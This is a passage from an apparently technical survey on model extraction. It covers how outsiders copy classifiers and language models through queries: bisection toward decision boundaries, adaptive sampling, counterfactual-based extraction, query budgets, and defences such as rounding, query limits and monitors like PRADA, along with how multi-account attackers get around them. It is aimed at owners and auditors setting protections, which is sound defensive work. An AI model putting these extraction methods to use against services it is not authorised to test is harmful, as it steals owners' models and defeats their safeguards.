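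One of the four methods, which the paper calls a uniform design, applied the greedy k-center rule to a large pool of random inputs, repeatedly adding the input farthest from those already chosen. The other three used earlier outputs to choose the next input.

For Gaussian-process surrogates, adaptive designs reached the required accuracy sooner on 10 of the 16 functions and saved up to 67 per cent of the runs. For each of the other two surrogates, which rely partly or wholly on polynomials, they did so on only 7 functions, and in the worst cases they needed 43 and 33 per cent more runs than the even design. Su and colleagues used the best of the three adaptive rules in each comparison, so an analyst who had to choose one rule in advance would do worse than these results suggest.

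Su and colleagues explain that their functions are about equally hard to approximate everywhere, so no region needs many extra runs. A classifier's labels change only at the decision boundary, and most queries to a loan classifier with two features are far from it, so the even design's good results should not carry over to that case. They may carry over better to a classifier with many features, or to a target that returns smoothly varying probabilities.

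The greedy k-center rule did much worse than random selection against graph networks, but the goals differ. Su and colleagues needed accurate outputs up to the 99.9th percentile, so runs at unusual inputs were useful. Unusual applicants have little effect on fidelity measured on real applicants.

The study also compared the farthest-point rule with Latin hypercube and Sobol designs, but on only one function, with six inputs and a Gaussian-process surrogate. The farthest-point rule gave the most accurate estimates, perhaps partly because it sampled more extreme input values. Su and colleagues mapped the Latin hypercube and Sobol points through the input distributions, which put most of those points among typical values.

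## Using earlier answers to place later queries

When the target model returns only labels, most answers to a fixed design are predictable. If an outsider puts 10,000 queries on a 100 × 100 grid over the unit square, about 9,800 return the same label as the four queries next to them. Only the 200 or so beside the bank's diagonal boundary help much to locate it. Once earlier answers have shown roughly where the boundary is, an adaptive design can place later queries near it, where the label is still in doubt.

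### Halving the distance to the boundary

The simplest adaptive method is bisection. The outsider takes a refused applicant and an approved one, queries the point midway between them, and keeps the half whose ends have different labels. Suppose the bank has refused (0.2, 0.2) and approved (0.8, 1), which are 1 apart.

| Query | Applicant | Total | Answer | Length still in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
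| 1 | (0.500, 0.600) | 1.100 | approve | 1/2 |
| 2 | (0.350, 0.400) | 0.750 | refuse | 1/4 |
| 3 | (0.425, 0.500) | 0.925 | refuse | 1/8 |
| 4 | (0.463, 0.550) | 1.013 | approve | 1/16 |
| 5 | (0.444, 0.525) | 0.969 | refuse | 1/32 |
| 6 | (0.453, 0.538) | 0.991 | refuse | 1/64 |
| 7 | (0.458, 0.544) | 1.002 | approve | 1/128 |
| 8 | (0.455, 0.541) | 0.996 | refuse | 1/256 |

Eight queries narrow the crossing's location to an interval 1/256 of the original distance, or about 0.004. Evenly spaced sampling would take 255 queries on the same line to do that.

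If the outsider knows that the boundary is straight, two crossings are enough to draw it. One search could run up the square at an income of 0.1 and another at an income of 0.9. The two searches take 20 queries, including the four end points. A line through the midpoints of the two remaining gaps classifies less than 0.3 per cent of the square differently from the bank. With ten features, a flat boundary takes ten crossings, or about 100 queries, although small errors in the crossings can cause larger errors in the boundary if the crossings lie close together.

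For a curved boundary, the outsider has to choose between finding more crossings and locating each one more precisely. Suppose the boundary is an arc of radius R = 0.5 and neighbouring crossings are L = 0.14 apart. A straight line between two neighbouring crossings strays from the arc by up to L²/(8R) = 0.005, so locating each crossing to within 0.004 is about precise enough. Halving the intervals around the crossings further would waste queries until the outsider had found more crossings.

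### What the first stage has to find

Bisection needs two points with different labels to start from, and it finds only one boundary crossing between them. Suppose the bank sends applicants to a manager if their income and savings are both between 0.7 and 0.8. The line from a refusal at (0.2, 0.2) to an approval at (0.9, 0.9) passes through that region. But the bank approves the midpoint, (0.55, 0.55), so the search continues between the refusal and the midpoint and never queries that region.

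The remedy is to spread a first batch of queries over the whole region. A 10 × 10 grid always hits an axis-aligned square covering 1 per cent of the region, which 100 random queries would miss 37 per cent of the time. A space-filling design is therefore useful for the first batch even if all later queries are adaptive.

To map where a simulated machine fails, *An innovative adaptive kriging approach for efficient binary classification of mechanical problems* (2019) recommends scanning the whole space for separate class regions before sampling near their edges. Its method then searches for the largest Voronoi cell that indicates a change of class.

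The first stage must also find separate pieces of boundary between the same two classes. If the bank refused applicants in two unconnected regions, a search that started from one refusal could trace the whole edge of that region and never find the other. Two approvals on either side of a narrow strip of refusals don't reveal the strip. So the number of classes found is a poor guide to whether the first stage has run long enough.

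### Querying where the surrogate is unsure

Bisection works on one pair of applicants at a time. Uncertainty sampling uses all the answers so far:

1. Train a surrogate on the queries already sent.
2. Generate many candidate inputs, which takes no queries.
3. Send the candidates about which the surrogate is least sure, such as those with a predicted probability of approval closest to one half.
4. Retrain the surrogate and repeat.

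This works under label-only access because the uncertainty comes from the surrogate.

Tramèr and colleagues brought the method to model extraction in 2016. They compared surrogates trained on uniform random queries, on queries found by line search near the boundary, and on queries sent in rounds, where the first round was uniform and each later round was close to the current surrogate's boundary. Sending queries in rounds was generally the most efficient. Line search is at a disadvantage when there are many classes, because it has to start again for each pair of classes that share a boundary. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, then treated extraction as a form of active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. An outsider who can send any input has more freedom than a learner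 who must choose from a pool.

Uncertainty sampling can waste queries when it sends them in batches. In a batch of ten, for example, the candidates closest to the surrogate's boundary may all be near one another, in which case the other nine answers add little to the first.

Basudhar and Missoum (2008), in *Adaptive explicit decision functions for probabilistic design and optimization*, dealt with a similar problem in engineering. They start from a designed sample, train a support vector classifier on the outcomes, and then refine its boundary with further runs. *Explicit Mapping of Acoustic Regimes For Wind Instruments* (2014) gives the rule for the next point as

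maximize ‖x − x_nearest‖, subject to s(x) = 0,

where x_nearest is the closest existing point and s(x) is the classifier's score, which is zero on its boundary. The next run therefore goes on the estimated boundary, as far as possible from every earlier run.

Their follow-up, *An improved adaptive sampling scheme for the construction of explicit boundaries* (2010), used small centroidal Voronoi designs for the first stage. It also fixed a fault called locking, which can occur where the classifier's boundary runs close to points of one class but far from any point of the other. A new point on the boundary then usually gets the nearby class's label, and the boundary barely moves. To fix this, the scheme adds one point for every two ordinary ones, on the side of the estimated boundary where the other class is scarce. If that point's label differs from the classifier's prediction, the boundary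 moves a long way.

In a two-feature test that began with 20 points, the version without these extra points still misplaced several stretches of the boundary after 50 rounds, while the new version came close to the true curve everywhere. With three, five and seven features, the final surrogates misclassified less than 0.1 per cent of the box. Those targets were cubic polynomials, though, and the method had selected cubic surrogates, so it had the right form of surrogate in addition to well-placed points.

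### When an even design beats boundary sampling

Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, tested how much the spread of points along the boundary matters. They trained support vector classifiers on two-class labels as surrogates for three wavy boundaries in a square, each with more waves than the last. Every run began with ten points from a low-discrepancy sequence and added more in batches, up to a total of 100 or 150. They repeated each test from 200 different starts. One of the methods they compared kept adding evenly spread points without using the labels.

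On the gentlest boundary, every adaptive method eventually did well, although plain uncertainty sampling lagged at first. On the second boundary, plain uncertainty sampling did worse than the even design on an important measure, the largest distance between the true and estimated boundaries, because it missed whole stretches of the curve. Clustering the uncertain candidates with k-means and sending the cluster centres had the same fault. Methods that picked a well-spread subset of the uncertain candidates avoided it, and only they beat the even design on that measure for the two wavier boundaries.

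On the waviest boundary, the even design did better than all the adaptive methods early on. Ten points were too few to capture that many bends, so the first surrogates were badly wrong, and the adaptive methods used them to choose the next queries. Betti and colleagues suggest a larger first stage if the outsider expects a complicated boundary, but the outsider seldom knows this in advance.

Their own method also changes how to find candidates. With many features, a pool of 2,000 candidates spread over the box has few close to the boundary. They define

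U(x) = (β/2) · f(x)²,

where f(x) is the surrogate's score and β is a constant. If U is the height of a landscape, the surrogate's boundary is the floor of a valley, and a simulated ball with some momentum travels along it. The method records many positions along the way and sends a well-spread subset of them. This takes about a minute of computing for a run of 200 points and no queries. From four features upwards, it reached high scores more reliably than choosing from a fixed pool did. The test went only as far as six features, and the boundary was a smooth cubic.

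These are simulators rather than target models, but their labels are noise-free and the surrogate is trained only on them, so the setting closely resembles label-only extraction. The main difference is in the scoring, because missing a stretch of boundary is a serious problem for an engineer who needs to know where a machine fails, but may lower an extracted surrogate's fidelity by only a point or two.

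### Cutpurse on tabular data

The fullest recent test of adaptive placement on tabular classifiers is the attack by Magara and colleagues, called Cutpurse. It starts from one real record per class and combines three kinds of query:

- up to 15 distant queries, which explore places that the starting records don't cover
- bisection between up to ten pairs of starting records with different labels, with eight queries for each pair
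- changes to one feature at a time, which set the feature just below or just above a quartile of the attacker's own data.

The third kind uses the remaining budget. The experiments covered six data sets and five kinds of target: logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, a decision tree and a random forest. The budget was 1,000 queries, or 100 for the small breast cancer data set. Magara and colleagues divided each data set ten times and trained a new target each time. The targets returned probabilities, and the surrogate was always the same kind of model as the target, which makes copying easier.

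The next table shows the gains in fidelity, averaged over the five kinds of target. The quartile column uses results from a simpler attack and compares steps from quartiles with steps of one unit from the feature's current value. The last column shows the combined gain from adding the distant queries and bisection to an attack that already uses quartiles.

| Data set | Continuous features | Quartiles | Distant queries and bisection |
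|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 7 of 7 | +28.3 | +6.2 |
| Pendigits | 16 of 16 | +7.5 | +10.1 |
| Breast cancer | 30 of 30 | +1.3 | +6.3 |
| Adult | 3 of 11 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Nursery | 0 of 8 | +1.3 | −3.4 |
| Mushroom | 0 of 21 | +1.3 | −0.1 |

On the crop data, which has 17 classes, using quartiles raised fidelity by 15 to 41 points, depending on the target. The gain is so large partly because the alternative, a step of one unit, performed so poorly. One unit is a tiny change in a feature that ranges over hundreds of units, so those queries stayed close to the starting records, unlike the points of a space-filling design.

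The quartiles in that test came from an explanation the service returned with each prediction, but the attacker doesn't need that explanation. Quartiles from the attacker's own data did slightly better on average in the 12 cases where Magara and colleagues compared the two. For logistic regression on the crop data, even quartiles estimated from a single record per class gave a gain of 40.7 points, compared with 40.9 for the service's quartiles. Re-estimating the quartiles from the attack's queries worked less well, because those queries bunch near the decision boundary and no longer resemble the data.

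Distant queries and bisection together gained 5.9 points on the four data sets with continuous features and lost 1.7 points on the two without any. Bisection makes little sense for categories. If 1 stands for "employed", 2 for "retired" and 3 for "student", the midpoint between "employed" and "student" is "retired". On Nursery, the distant and bisection queries lowered fidelity for the naive Bayes target from 90.4 to 80.9 per cent, because they took the place of one-feature changes that would have been more useful.

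Bisection helped most when the target was a random forest or a logistic regression. In an earlier version of the experiment, with one split of each data set, it raised fidelity by 4.7 points for random forests and 2.5 points for logistic regressions, compared with 1.6 points across all five kinds of target. These figures include some of the effect of the quartile steps, so the gain from bisection alone is probably smaller.

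The first two kinds of query take at most 95 queries from a budget of 1,000, but can take 55 from a budget of 100. With the smaller budget, the attack sometimes fell behind simpler ones, though it had caught up by 250 queries in the examples that Magara and colleagues report. A small budget is awkward for the crop data because 17 classes form 136 pairs, and five bisections can examine only five of them. A budget of 100 was less of a problem for the breast cancer data, which have just two classes. The extra queries still helped with four of the five targets there, but each test set had only 85 records, so one record is worth 1.2 percentage points.

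The results show which additions improve a search that starts from a few real records. No version of the attack used uniform random or space-filling queries alone, so the results don't show whether that search beats a space-filling design with the same number of queries.

### Adaptive queries on images

Oliynyk and colleagues compared adaptive queries with random selection from a pool of generated images, using targets that return only labels. Their active learning method first trains a surrogate on a random batch. In each later round, it finds the images that need the smallest alteration to change the surrogate's prediction, then uses k-center selection to choose a varied half of them. Another method queries the target with random images and with copies altered just enough to change the surrogate's prediction. A combined method alters the images chosen by active learning. The table gives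 the change in fidelity compared with random selection, averaged over three targets.

| Queries | Active learning | Altered images | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.4 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| 5,000 | +0.3 | −1.8 | −0.3 |
| 10,000 | +4.5 | −0.4 | +2.5 |
| 20,000 | +2.8 | +0.7 | +1.8 |

Active learning made almost no difference on average with up to 5,000 queries, and it lowered fidelity in three of the six cases. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that the first batch was too small to train a surrogate that could identify informative images. Betti and colleagues saw the same problem on their waviest curve.

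Some of the gain at larger budgets may be luck. Each setting seems to have produced only one surrogate, and for one target the fidelity of random selection fell from 72.1 per cent with 5,000 queries to 69.2 per cent with 20,000. More data from the same source should not make a surrogate worse, so differences of a few points are probably within the noise. For that target, active learning with 20,000 queries reached 73.6 per cent, about 4.5 points above random selection with the same budget but only 1.5 points above random selection with 5,000 queries.

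Adaptive queries helped less when the queries were real photographs. For one target and budgets of up to 20,000 queries, they raised fidelity by 0.5 to 1.7 points, and those figures appear to come from the best of the three methods in each setting. Using photographs from the right data set instead of a similar one made several times as much difference.

The attack in *Efficient Model Extraction via Boundary Sampling* (Biton Dor and Mirsky, 2024) uses random noise instead of realistic images. It sends the target up to 20,000 noise images, keeps the 30 per cent for which the target's highest class probability is lowest, and adds more noise to these to make the next batch. Over dozens of rounds, the images gather along the target's decision boundaries. The ranking uses the target's probabilities, so the attack can't run in this form with label-only access.

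They also ran the search in reverse, keeping the images with the highest probabilities, and tried splitting the budget equally between the two. These are the resulting accuracies:

| Data set | Queries | Near boundaries | High confidence | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.62 million | 86.3% | 73.9% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.82 million | 74.6% | 73.7% | 74.4% |
| Monkey species | 1.41 million | 73.5% | 68.3% | 60.7% |

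Boundary queries gave clearly better surrogates on two of the three data sets, and on CIFAR-10 the difference was about as large as the stated error. But in the first few rounds, high-confidence queries gave the better surrogate. A new surrogate learns more from a few typical examples of each class than from a few borderline ones. The boundary search stopped improving once it no longer found new boundaries, and Biton Dor and Mirsky suggest restarting it from new random images when that happens. They measured accuracy, not fidelity, and did not compare either search with an equal number of random queries.

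### How earlier answers can mislead

A poor early surrogate does the most harm where its predictions are confident but wrong. Suppose the first surrogate predicts approval for everyone with an income of at least 0.5, whatever their savings. Uncertainty sampling then queries people with incomes near 0.5, and the bank approves those with high savings and refuses those with low savings. These answers correct the surrogate within a few queries. But if no early query fell among the manager's applicants at (0.75, 0.75), the surrogate wrongly predicts approval for them with high confidence, so uncertainty sampling never queries that region and the error remains.

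The surrogate's measure of uncertainty can also fail. In Podhajski and colleagues' graph experiments, choosing nodes by entropy did far worse than choosing them at random. With only 100 queries, a surrogate's probabilities are rough, and the nodes with the highest entropy may simply be atypical.

Bisection can also fail because the target returns wrong labels, either through noise or because its owner alters some answers on purpose. If the target mislabels 1 per cent of inputs, an eight-step bisection meets at least one wrong answer 7.7 per cent of the time. If only the first answer is wrong, the search moves into the half without the crossing, the remaining seven answers all agree, and the search converges on the mislabelled point.

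A run of seven such answers is a useful warning, because it would otherwise occur in only about one in 128 searches. Repeating a query may not help, because many services always return the same answer to the same input. The outsider can instead take a majority vote among three nearby points at each step. If the errors are independent, this reduces the chance of a failed search to about 0.2 per cent, but it triples the number of queries.

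Surrogates trained on thousands of labels are less fragile, because no single label determines where the other queries are placed. Oliynyk and colleagues tested two defences that changed about 1 per cent of the labels, and in most cases the surrogate's performance fell by no more than 1 per cent.

### Dividing the budget

A reasonable default is to use half the queries for an evenly spread first stage and the other half near the boundary. The first half limits how much accuracy can be lost. If the error of a fixed design shrinks as n^(−1/d), using half as many queries multiplies it by 2^(1/d). Even if every adaptive query were useless, the error would be 41 per cent higher with two features, 15 per cent with five and 7 per cent with ten. For the bank, that might mean an error of 4.5 per cent instead of 3.2.

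The possible gain is much larger. Suppose an outsider has 200 queries for the bank's square and puts 100 on a 10 × 10 grid. There are 18 pairs of neighbouring queries with different labels, each pair 0.1 apart. Halving each of these gaps five times takes 90 queries and locates the boundary within each gap to 0.003. That leaves ten queries for the places farthest from any earlier query. A single 14 × 14 grid uses 196 queries and locates the boundary only to within 0.07.

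With ten features, half of a 1,000-query budget pays for about 60 eight-step searches. That is plenty for a linear surrogate, which needs ten crossings, but very few for a nearest-label surrogate trying to trace a boundary with nine dimensions. The auditor should therefore change the split to suit the target:

- If a class or region with volume v must not be missed, the first stage needs about 3/v random queries, even if that takes more than half the budget.
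- If the boundary is known to be flat, the first stage can stop once it has found both labels.
- If most features are categories, bisection has little to work with, and the evidence from Cutpurse favours leaving it out.

Experiments give this rule only weak support. Researchers devote widely varying shares of their queries to the first stage and rarely test the choice. Betti and colleagues used 7 to 10 per cent, which was too little for their most complicated boundary. Biton Dor and Mirsky's first random batch was at most about 3 per cent of their queries, but even that was 20,000 images. Magara and colleagues chose their limit of 15 distant queries in an exploratory trial and did not adjust it for each target. The boundary search in *Sampling Unknown Decision Functions to Build Classifier Copies* used an even split, but with large budgets it usually did no better than purely random queries.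 So the second stage may not be worthwhile when queries are plentiful and the auditor scores the surrogate on uniform inputs.

An owner can test different splits by running the attack on their own model. With a 200-query budget, trying a quarter, a half and three quarters of the queries in the first stage, from 20 random starts each, takes 12,000 queries.

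## Setting the query budget

A model owner setting a query limit needs to know how few queries would let an outsider copy the model. That number depends heavily on what the model returns. For a linear model with ten features, it ranges from two to about 100.

### One answer that specifies a linear model

Suppose the bank refuses an applicant at (0.3, 0.4) and provides the nearest counterfactual, a common form of explanation that gives the closest input the model puts in another class. If distance is measured in a straight line, the shortest path from the applicant to the decision boundary meets it at a right angle. The counterfactual is therefore (0.45, 0.55), which adds 0.15 to both features. Equal changes mean equal weights, and 0.45 + 0.55 gives the threshold of 1. The outsider can tell from the refusal which side of the line is rejected, and now knows the whole rule.

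Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove that this works for any number of features if the distance is smooth, like straight-line distance. It fails for distances with corners, such as the sum of the absolute changes. By that measure, (0.6, 0.4), (0.3, 0.7) and every point between them are equally close to the refused applicant, so if the bank returns (0.6, 0.4), the outsider learns one point on the boundary but not its slope. With d features, Otto and colleagues need one counterfactual to find the direction in which the answers move and d more to find enough points on the boundary.

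Some services add a safety margin so that the applicant still gets the promised approval after a small slip. With a smooth distance, the margin doesn't change the count, but with other distances the outsider also needs d + 1 labels. Otto and colleagues assume the outsider knows the size of the margin.

The table compares these results with the d + 1 exact probabilities that specify a logistic regression and with bisection under label-only access. ε is the precision with which each boundary crossing is located, as a fraction of the length of the line searched. The last column uses ε = 1/256.

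| What the target model returns | Queries | With 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | d + 1 | 11 |
| Labels only | d(log₂(1/ε) + 2) | 100 |
| Nearest counterfactual, smooth distance | 1, plus a label | 2 |
| Nearest counterfactual, other distances | d + 1 | 11 |
| Counterfactual with a margin, smooth distance | 1, plus a label | 2 |
| Counterfactual with a margin, other distances | d + 1, plus d + 1 labels | 22 |

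Under label-only access, the number of queries grows with log(1/ε), so halving the error in every crossing takes only ten more queries with ten features. Under the guarantee for linear surrogates, halving the error with random queries takes twice as many queries. An auditor who tests only random queries could therefore badly overestimate the budget, especially at high fidelity.

The counterfactual results hold only if the answers are exact and the features can take any value. A bank that rounds its advice to the nearest £1,000, or suggests only changes that an applicant could make, doesn't meet those conditions. The outsider would then need more queries, though how many more depends on the rounding.

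Otto and colleagues also show how to work out which decisions are settled by a given set of answers. If the bank refuses (0.4, 0.5) and approves (0.6, 0.6), it must also approve (0.8, 0.7), because all three points lie on one line and a straight boundary can cross that line only once. A linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly, can check whether the decision for any applicant is settled. When the target is linear, a linear surrogate that fits all the answers can be wrong only where the decision is not settled. Its error is therefore at most the unsettled share of the square, and the auditor can stop querying when that share is small enough.

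### Copying trees box by box

Counterfactuals also make it possible to copy a decision tree exactly. The method that Khouna and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. Treat the whole region as one box.
2. Query the centre of a box and ask for the nearest input inside that box with a different class.
3. If there is one, cut the box in two at the new value of the feature that changed.
4. If there is none, give the whole box the label of its centre.
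5. Repeat until every box has a label.

Suppose the bank approves only applicants with an income of at least 0.7 and savings of at least 0.4. The first query, at (0.5, 0.5), returns a refusal and the counterfactual (0.7, 0.5), so the first cut is at an income of 0.7. One query confirms that the box below that income contains no approvals. In the box above it, a query at the centre (0.85, 0.5) returns an approval, and the nearest refusal is at savings of 0.4, so the second cut is there. Two more queries confirm that each of the resulting boxes has a single label, which makes the copy perfect after five queries in total.

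A tree with n thresholds takes at least 2n + 1 queries, one for each threshold and one for each of the n + 1 final boxes. It can take far more. If feature j has sⱼ thresholds, they divide the region into a grid of P = (s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1)…(s_d + 1) cells. In the worst case the method has to separate every cell from its neighbours, which takes P − 1 cuts and then P queries to confirm the labels, or

2P − 1

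queries in all. This happens when the first cuts don't simplify what is left, so that the method has to find the same thresholds again on both sides of each cut. With one threshold on each of ten features, the best case is 21 queries and the worst is 2,047. With three thresholds on each, the figures are 61 and about 2.1 million. Khouna and colleagues prove that querying somewhere other than the centre can't improve the worst case for any method that keeps dividing boxes in this way.

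Their experiments came much closer to the best case. On COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, they needed an average of 74 to 148 queries to copy random forests of 5 to 100 trees exactly. The largest forests had about 9,000 nodes. The number of queries grew roughly as the number of nodes to the power 0.38, so doubling the size of a forest required about 30 per cent more queries. The trees in a large forest overlap heavily, and a smaller tree can often represent the whole forest. COMPAS also has only five features, three of which take just two values, so there are probably few cells to find.

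The method needs a service that will find the nearest counterfactual inside any box the client specifies, and few real services are likely to offer that. Khouna and colleagues tested two simpler attacks that just train a surrogate on the counterfactuals, and both usually did better with approximate counterfactuals than with exact ones, perhaps because the approximate ones were more varied. An owner who offers exact counterfactuals should therefore test a method that makes full use of them.

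### Budgets in published attacks

No formula of this kind exists for the large neural networks that classify images, so the best guide is the budgets researchers have used. Most of the experiments reviewed in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* used fewer than 50,000 queries, and budgets between 10,000 and 50,000 were especially common. The budgets were usually between 0.01 and 1 query per image in the target's training set. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, this is 500 to 50,000 queries.

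Attacks without real images usually need 100 or more queries per training image, which comes to at least 5 million on CIFAR-10. An attacker with real photographs already knows roughly where realistic inputs lie, and the number of photographs limits how many they can send. Without photographs, the attacker has to train a generator and can judge whether its images are useful only from the target's answers. Early in training, most of those images look like noise. Some attacks also send several slightly altered versions of each image to estimate how the target's probabilities change, which multiplies the number of queries.

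The researchers chose these budgets as caps, and a surrogate may have stopped improving well before the cap. The budgets may also be larger than an outsider could use. The same review cites a survey of practitioners in which outsiders couldn't query most deployed models. Among the rest, some had limits below 100 or 1,000 queries, though having no limit was also common. Only a small fraction of the published attacks used fewer than 1,000 queries, so there is little evidence about the budgets many outsiders would have to work with.

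The number of queries per training example is a poor guide to the query budget for tabular models. Tramèr and colleagues copied a logistic regression on Amazon's service with 1,485 queries, or about 0.03 for each of the roughly 45,000 records in its data set, Adult. Copying a decision tree for German Credit took them 1.15 queries per record. A logistic regression has a fixed number of weights, so training it on ten times as many records doesn't make it harder to copy.

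More queries may not help when the target is a language model, which returns text instead of a class. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried four attacks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, using a target with 70 billion parameters and surrogates with 8 billion. The simplest attack trains the surrogate on the target's responses to a fixed set of prompts. The surrogate's average accuracy on six tasks was 60.7, 61.1 and 60.5 per cent at the three budgets. The similarity between its text and the target's fell from 0.34 to 0.14, on a scale where identical text scores 1, and it began to repeat itself much more often. Accuracy also fell for two of the other attacks and rose by only 0.6 points for the fourth. The surrogates could probably do many of the tasks before the attack, so they may have had little to learn from the target's answers.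 Liu and colleagues kept the same basic training settings at every budget, which could explain some of the decline.

### Vaguer answers, prices and limits

An owner can raise the number of queries needed to copy a model by returning less information in each answer. Tramèr and colleagues found that withholding probabilities can raise it up to a hundredfold for some models. Rounding the probabilities raises it less. Suppose an outsider queries the bank's logistic regression at (0.4, 0.5), (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.7). The exact probabilities are 0.269, 0.731 and 0.881. The next table shows the outsider's solutions to the three equations when these values are rounded.

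| Probabilities returned | Estimated weights | Fidelity on the square |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27, 0.73, 0.88 | 9.95 and 9.96 | 99.96% |
| 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 | 8.47 and 10.99 | 94.3% |

Rounding the probabilities to two decimal places gives almost no protection, and even rounding to one still allows a good copy after three queries. But rounding makes the placement of queries matter again. At (0.9, 0.9) the probability of approval is 0.9997, which rounds to 1, so the equation has no finite solution and the query gives no more information than a label.

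The form of an explanation matters as much as the probabilities. If a bank with a linear model withholds probabilities but returns exact counterfactuals under straight-line distance, it makes the model easier to copy, because two answers are enough. With 100 features and a distance that has corners, Otto and colleagues' result gives 101 queries, or 202 if the bank adds a margin. An owner can also make copying harder by refusing incomplete inputs. Most of the services that Tramèr and colleagues examined accepted queries with some features left blank, which made some of the researchers' attacks much more effective.

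Prices have to be high to deter anyone from copying a simple model. In 2016, BigML charged between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 predictions, so the largest attack Tramèr and colleagues report on that service, which used 4,013 queries, would have cost at most about $20. If a competitor would have to spend £50,000 to build a similar loan model, and a copy takes 10,000 queries, the price would have to exceed £5 per query before copying cost more than building. Few honest customers would pay that. Prices are a better defence against attacks that need millions of queries. Even at $0.50 per 1,000 queries, Google's minimum in 2016, 5 million queries would cost $2,500.

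Query limits work better for small models because they don't depend on what a copy is worth. At 100 queries a day, an attack that needs 10,000 takes more than three months. If the bank retrains its model every month, the early answers come from a model it no longer uses.

The computing required of a client can also vary by query. In 2022, Dziedzic and colleagues proposed making clients solve a computational puzzle before reading each answer, with harder puzzles for queries that reveal more about the model. An ordinary customer would hardly notice the delay, while someone copying the model would need much more computing. Copying the model would still take the same number of queries, so an auditor would have to measure the computing required as well.

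### Spotting unusual queries

Another defence is to watch for clients whose queries don't look like ordinary use. PRADA (Juuti et al., 2019) tracks the distances between a client's queries and flags the client when the distribution of those distances differs from that of honest clients. According to *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, PRADA can cut off a suspicious client after as few as 100 queries.

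Evenly spread queries should be easy to recognize by their spacing. In a 10 × 10 grid on the unit square, every query is exactly 0.1 from its nearest neighbour. With 100 uniform random queries, that distance averages about 0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.026. The distances between real applicants vary even more, because many applicants are nearly identical and a few are unlike anyone else.

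The other is the region they cover. In the earlier example, only 10 per cent of real applicants were above the median for income and below it for savings, or the reverse, but mapping the two features separately put half of the queries there. The bank would expect about 10 of these mixed cases among 100 ordinary applicants, with a standard deviation of 3, so a client who sent 50 in 100 queries would stand out. Uniform random queries from the same region would stand out just as much, so using them instead of a space-filling design would hide very little. This is an inference from geometry, because there seem to be no published tests of such monitors on Latin hypercube, Sobol or centroidal Voronoi queries.

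In the closest test, which used text, Liu and colleagues gave three monitors batches of 50 prompts sent to a language model. One attack drew its prompts from a fixed pool of mostly real user requests. The other generated nearly all of its prompts from templates and follow-up questions. The table shows the share of batches that set off an alarm.

| Monitor | Prompts from a pool | Generated prompts | Ordinary use |
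|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |

MMD compares a batch with ordinary traffic, and SEAT checks for prompts that resemble one another. Both flagged the generated prompts every time but almost never flagged those from the pool. This fits the idea that artificial queries look different, but the generated prompts probably stood out because they were too similar, whereas a space-filling design would stand out because its queries are too evenly spaced. PRADA's poor result may not apply to tabular data either, since it was designed for classifiers. The false-alarm rates come from only four batches of ordinary use, so PRADA's 25 per cent is a single false alarm.

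False alarms matter because attackers are rare. Liu and colleagues set the alarm thresholds for MMD and PRADA so that about one ordinary batch in 20 would exceed them. If a service has 1,000 honest clients and one attacker, and each sends one batch, about 50 honest clients will trigger an alarm. Even if the monitor always catches the attacker, only about one in 51 flagged clients will be an attacker. An alarm therefore justifies reviewing an account, but it is a poor reason to close one automatically.

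Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) object in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* that monitors judge each account separately and so can miss an attacker who controls many of them. The owner therefore can't assume that the limit on one account is an attacker's whole budget. Their alternative, for generative models whose responses depend partly on chance, links the random numbers behind similar requests from different accounts. Extra accounts then give the attacker less new information, while the responses to any single account look normal. In the simplest version, a bound on the gap between the surrogate's training error and its true error shrinks with the number of queries per account instead of the total. With 50 accounts, that makes the bound about seven times as large. The method can't protect the bank's classifier, which always gives the same applicant the same answer.

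Diao and colleagues also describe a 2020 defence that gives wrong answers only to inputs unlike the training data. It would corrupt many of the labels in a space-filling design. But some honest applicants are also unlike the training data, and a bank can hardly give them wrong decisions on purpose.

### A worked audit

Suppose the bank wants to limit the number of queries so that no outsider can copy its new loan model with 97 per cent fidelity. The model uses several features and returns only labels. The auditor runs two attacks, one with uniform random queries and one with adaptive queries, from 20 random starts each, and measures the average error (100 per cent minus fidelity).

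| Queries | Error, random | Error, adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 12.0% | 14.0% |
| 256 | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| 512 | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| 1,024 | 5.2% | 3.2% |

For random queries, each doubling reduces the error by about a quarter. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the four points therefore lie close to a straight line. Its slope is

s = log(5.2/12.0)/log(1,024/128) = −0.40.

If the line continues, the number of queries that gives an error e is

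n = 1,024 × (5.2/e)^(1/0.40).

For an error of 3 per cent, this gives about 4,050 queries. The slope for adaptive queries is −0.71, and the same calculation gives about 1,100. The bank has to base its limit on the more efficient attack, so the limit must be below 1,100 queries. If the bank couldn't tolerate even 90 per cent fidelity, the choice of attack wouldn't matter, because both would reach it with about 200 queries.

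These are averages, and a single attack might do better. Suppose the adaptive attack's error is normally distributed across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. With a limit of 1,000 queries, the average error would be 3.3 per cent, and more than a quarter of attacks would reach 97 per cent fidelity. With a limit of 750, the average error would be 4 per cent, and only about 2 per cent of attacks would reach that fidelity, since they would have to do two standard deviations better than average.

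The auditor should also say how uncertain the forecast is. If the slope for random queries could be anywhere from −0.36 to −0.44, the budget is between 3,600 and 4,700 queries for 97 per cent fidelity and between 43,000 and 100,000 for 99 per cent. The second range is wider because a small error in the slope matters more the further the line extends beyond the measurements.

A straight line can also be the wrong shape. Suppose the surrogate is too simple and can never get below an error of 2 per cent, while the rest of its error shrinks as 1/√n:

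e = 2 + 10 × √(128/n).

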